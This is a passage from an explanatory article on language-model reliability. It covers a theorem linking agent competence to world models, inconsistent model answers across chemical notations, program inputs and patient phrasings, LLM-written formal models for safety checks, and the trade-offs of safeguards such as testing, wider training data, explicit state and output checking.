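The proof uses goals for which the agent's best first move depends on how likely an action is to succeed. Suppose a robot's lift button works 70% of the time. A tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve either by turning left and then getting at most $k$ successes in 100 presses, or by turning right and then getting more than $k$. A competent robot turns right when $k$ is low and left when $k$ is high, and it switches at around $k=70$. The tester can therefore estimate the probability by varying $k$ and finding where the robot's first move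 changes.

This goal has 201 subgoals. With $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.05. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore allows a competent agent to ignore rare events.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents with narrow competence. The same paper proves that an agent can be perfect at every goal that depends only on the next step, even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs no world model. A network that predicts the next turn on familiar routes is similarly narrow, so its incoherence doesn't contradict the theorem.

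In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the result may hold in more cases than the proof covers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or observe only part of the state. The extended theorem also requires agents to be competent at fewer goals.

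The theorem is still of limited help to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. To apply it, they must already know that the model succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, which is usually what they want to find out. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents, which are often the main worry.

### Inconsistent answers in chemistry, code and medicine

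Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways. Acetic acid is "ethanoic acid" in systematic IUPAC naming and "CC(=O)O" in SMILES, a notation that lists atoms by following the bonds. The notation does not affect how the molecule reacts, so a chemist's prediction should not depend on it.

Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, gave language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and o3-mini, 300 reactions in each of two notations and asked for the product. This is a compression test with two notations in place of two histories. After a correction for chance, the models' two answers agreed in at most 1% of cases.

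Low accuracy explains part of this, because there are many ways to get a product wrong and two wrong answers seldom match. The experimental setup matters too. Yan and colleagues found that o3-mini correctly translated between the notations only 0.3% of the time, but *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, at medium and high reasoning settings, the model correctly named about 80% of one set of molecules from SMILES.

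Newer models depend less on the notation, but it still affects their answers. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) asked GPT-5 to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. It was right 92.2% of the time with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) compared nine notations on 16 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that none was best for every task.

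For code, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of 684 short programs. They used each program's original input from a public benchmark and ten altered inputs:

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with all altered inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
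| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for 56% of programs. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been only about 10%, so its errors were concentrated in particular programs.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing the smaller model may have made it more robust. Alternatively, the default settings they used may have given the two models different amounts of reasoning, in which case the drop may reflect the settings more than GPT-5.2's abilities.

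Language models now routinely score high on standard medical questions. Four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on a task closer to actual use. They asked the models whether a patient should stay at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral, then changed the patient's gender or tone of writing.

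GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its accuracy fell by ten points when the patient wrote in a more emotional or colloquial way. Rewording a message this way might accidentally change its medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average across all the changes, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2.

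The physicians' accuracy hardly changed in these cases, but that was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority advice was stable. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much steadier physicians are than the models. It still shows that the models changed their advice in cases where most physicians saw no reason to.

### Formal models written by language models

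A language model can also write a world model for other software to use. For example, a planner could use it to check whether a robot's next action might lead to irreversible harm. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write such world models.

Each language model described nine simple games three times, which gave 135 formal models. Each formal model lists the players, states, actions and transition probabilities, and what each player can see. All but one passed a mechanical audit, which checked, among other things, that the formal model ran and that its probabilities added up to one. The researchers then compared the 134 valid models with reference versions they had written, and only 28 matched. The average F1 score for agreement in structure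 was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

A mismatch is not always an error. The car park with three spaces has four states if you count the cars, but eight if you record which spaces are full. Both descriptions are correct, but comparing their structure can still produce a lower score because they differ. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, with game averages ranging from 0.095 to 0.634, which suggests that some games have several reasonable descriptions.

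Some mismatches were real mistakes, however. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. We therefore cannot tell from the study how many of the 106 mismatches were mistakes. A match also does not guarantee that a model is right throughout, because the comparison stopped after three transitions. The language models worked with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

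For a safety check, the kind of mistake matters more than how many there are. If the formal model omits a route to an accident, even a correct planner will approve a dangerous action. If it adds a way to undo harm that does not exist in reality, the planner will treat permanent harm as reversible. In the study's more open-ended scenarios, four of the five language models mostly left out structure that the researchers expected.

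A mechanical audit is therefore not enough to justify using such a model in a safety check. A better test would run the same safety check with several independently written models and have a person review any differences in the results. This would ignore differences between the models that don't affect the result, but it would also miss any mistake they all share. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the differences between models affect planning or safety calculations, so we don't know how often the results would differ.

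### Comparing the safeguards

Someone deploying a model has four main ways to reduce these risks, and can combine them:

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test rare and altered cases | Finding the right answers | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Widen the training data | More data, and the ability to retrain | Cases outside the wider data |
| Keep the state in software | Defining the state and recording it | Wrong entries |
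| Check outputs against the rules | Writing the rules, and repeated attempts | Answers that are legal but wrong |

Testing shows where a model fails but does not improve it. The cost of testing depends on where the right answers come from. Spiess and colleagues got the right answers by running the programs, and used only ten altered inputs per program to limit the cost of querying the models. Gourabathina and colleagues needed 7,356 judgments from physicians.

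Wider training data can reduce these failures. When Yan and colleagues increased GPT-2's training set from 80,000 reactions to a million, with each molecule written in both notations, the model became more accurate and more consistent. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than the smallest. The researchers also penalised the model for answering differently in the two notations, which made it more consistent but hardly more accurate. A model can be consistent while giving the same wrong answer in both notations, so consistency alone is a poor target.

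Specialised training can also make a model less flexible. Raja and colleagues found that models trained for chemistry did well with SMILES but much worse with notations that list atoms and bonds explicitly.

Giving a model the state explicitly helps because the model no longer has to reconstruct it. Runcie and colleagues designed MolJSON, a notation that lists every atom and bond. With it, GPT-5 solved 98.5% of the shortest-path questions and wrote about half as much text as it did with SMILES. But the list has to be correct, and GPT-5 made a mistake with 29% of molecules when it had to convert IUPAC names to MolJSON itself. Ordinary conversion software is therefore safer where it exists.

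In medicine, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) similarly reports that a software harness made diagnoses less sensitive to changes that added no medical information, such as repeated evidence. These changes altered 8.3% to 31.7% of diagnoses without the harness and 1.1% to 3.8% with it. However, two runs that both end without a diagnosis count as agreement, so a harness that made models withhold a diagnosis more often would also make them look more stable.

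Checking outputs works best where a program can recognise a correct answer. GPT-5 produced a molecule that met a list of requirements 64% of the time in SMILES. A program can check those requirements and ask for another attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate within three tries would be

$$1-0.36^3\approx 95\%.$$

But errors are more common with some molecules than others. GPT-5 succeeded only 42% of the time on molecules with fused rings. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries would be about 80%.

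A check on a model's output can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. A chess program can reject every illegal move a model makes, but the model can still lose by playing bad legal moves. No comparable program can tell whether a patient needs to see a doctor.

### Are these failures marginal?

Defenders of current models can object that this concern is out of date because the best models of 2026 do so well in mathematics and programming that their remaining failures are too rare to matter much. The strongest support among these studies is that Gemini 3 Pro did as well on altered inputs as on the originals, and still got 98.4% of programs right after the researchers renamed the variables. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on unfamiliar games also supports the objection. The theorem offers some support too, since an agent that really is competent across enough long-range goals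 must have a model of its environment.

This is a good argument against the claim that language models can only handle familiar cases, but a weaker reason to trust a particular model in a particular job. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on the original inputs, but Gemini 3 Pro, as tested, was far more reliable on the altered ones. Even Gemini 3 Pro predicted the right error only 48.6% of the time when an altered input made a program crash, though the prompt asked for an output value and may have discouraged it from predicting a crash.

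Mathematics and programming are also unusually easy to check. A proof checker or a set of software tests can reject many wrong answers before anyone relies on them, so a model can be very useful there even if it often fails on the first attempt. Success there is weaker evidence that a model can be relied on for medical advice, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed. The defender is probably right that occasional incoherence matters little for tasks with easy, reliable checks. For medical triage, the defender's case would be much stronger if the leading models of 2026 gave stable advice in a study like that of Gourabathina and colleagues, which tested only older models.
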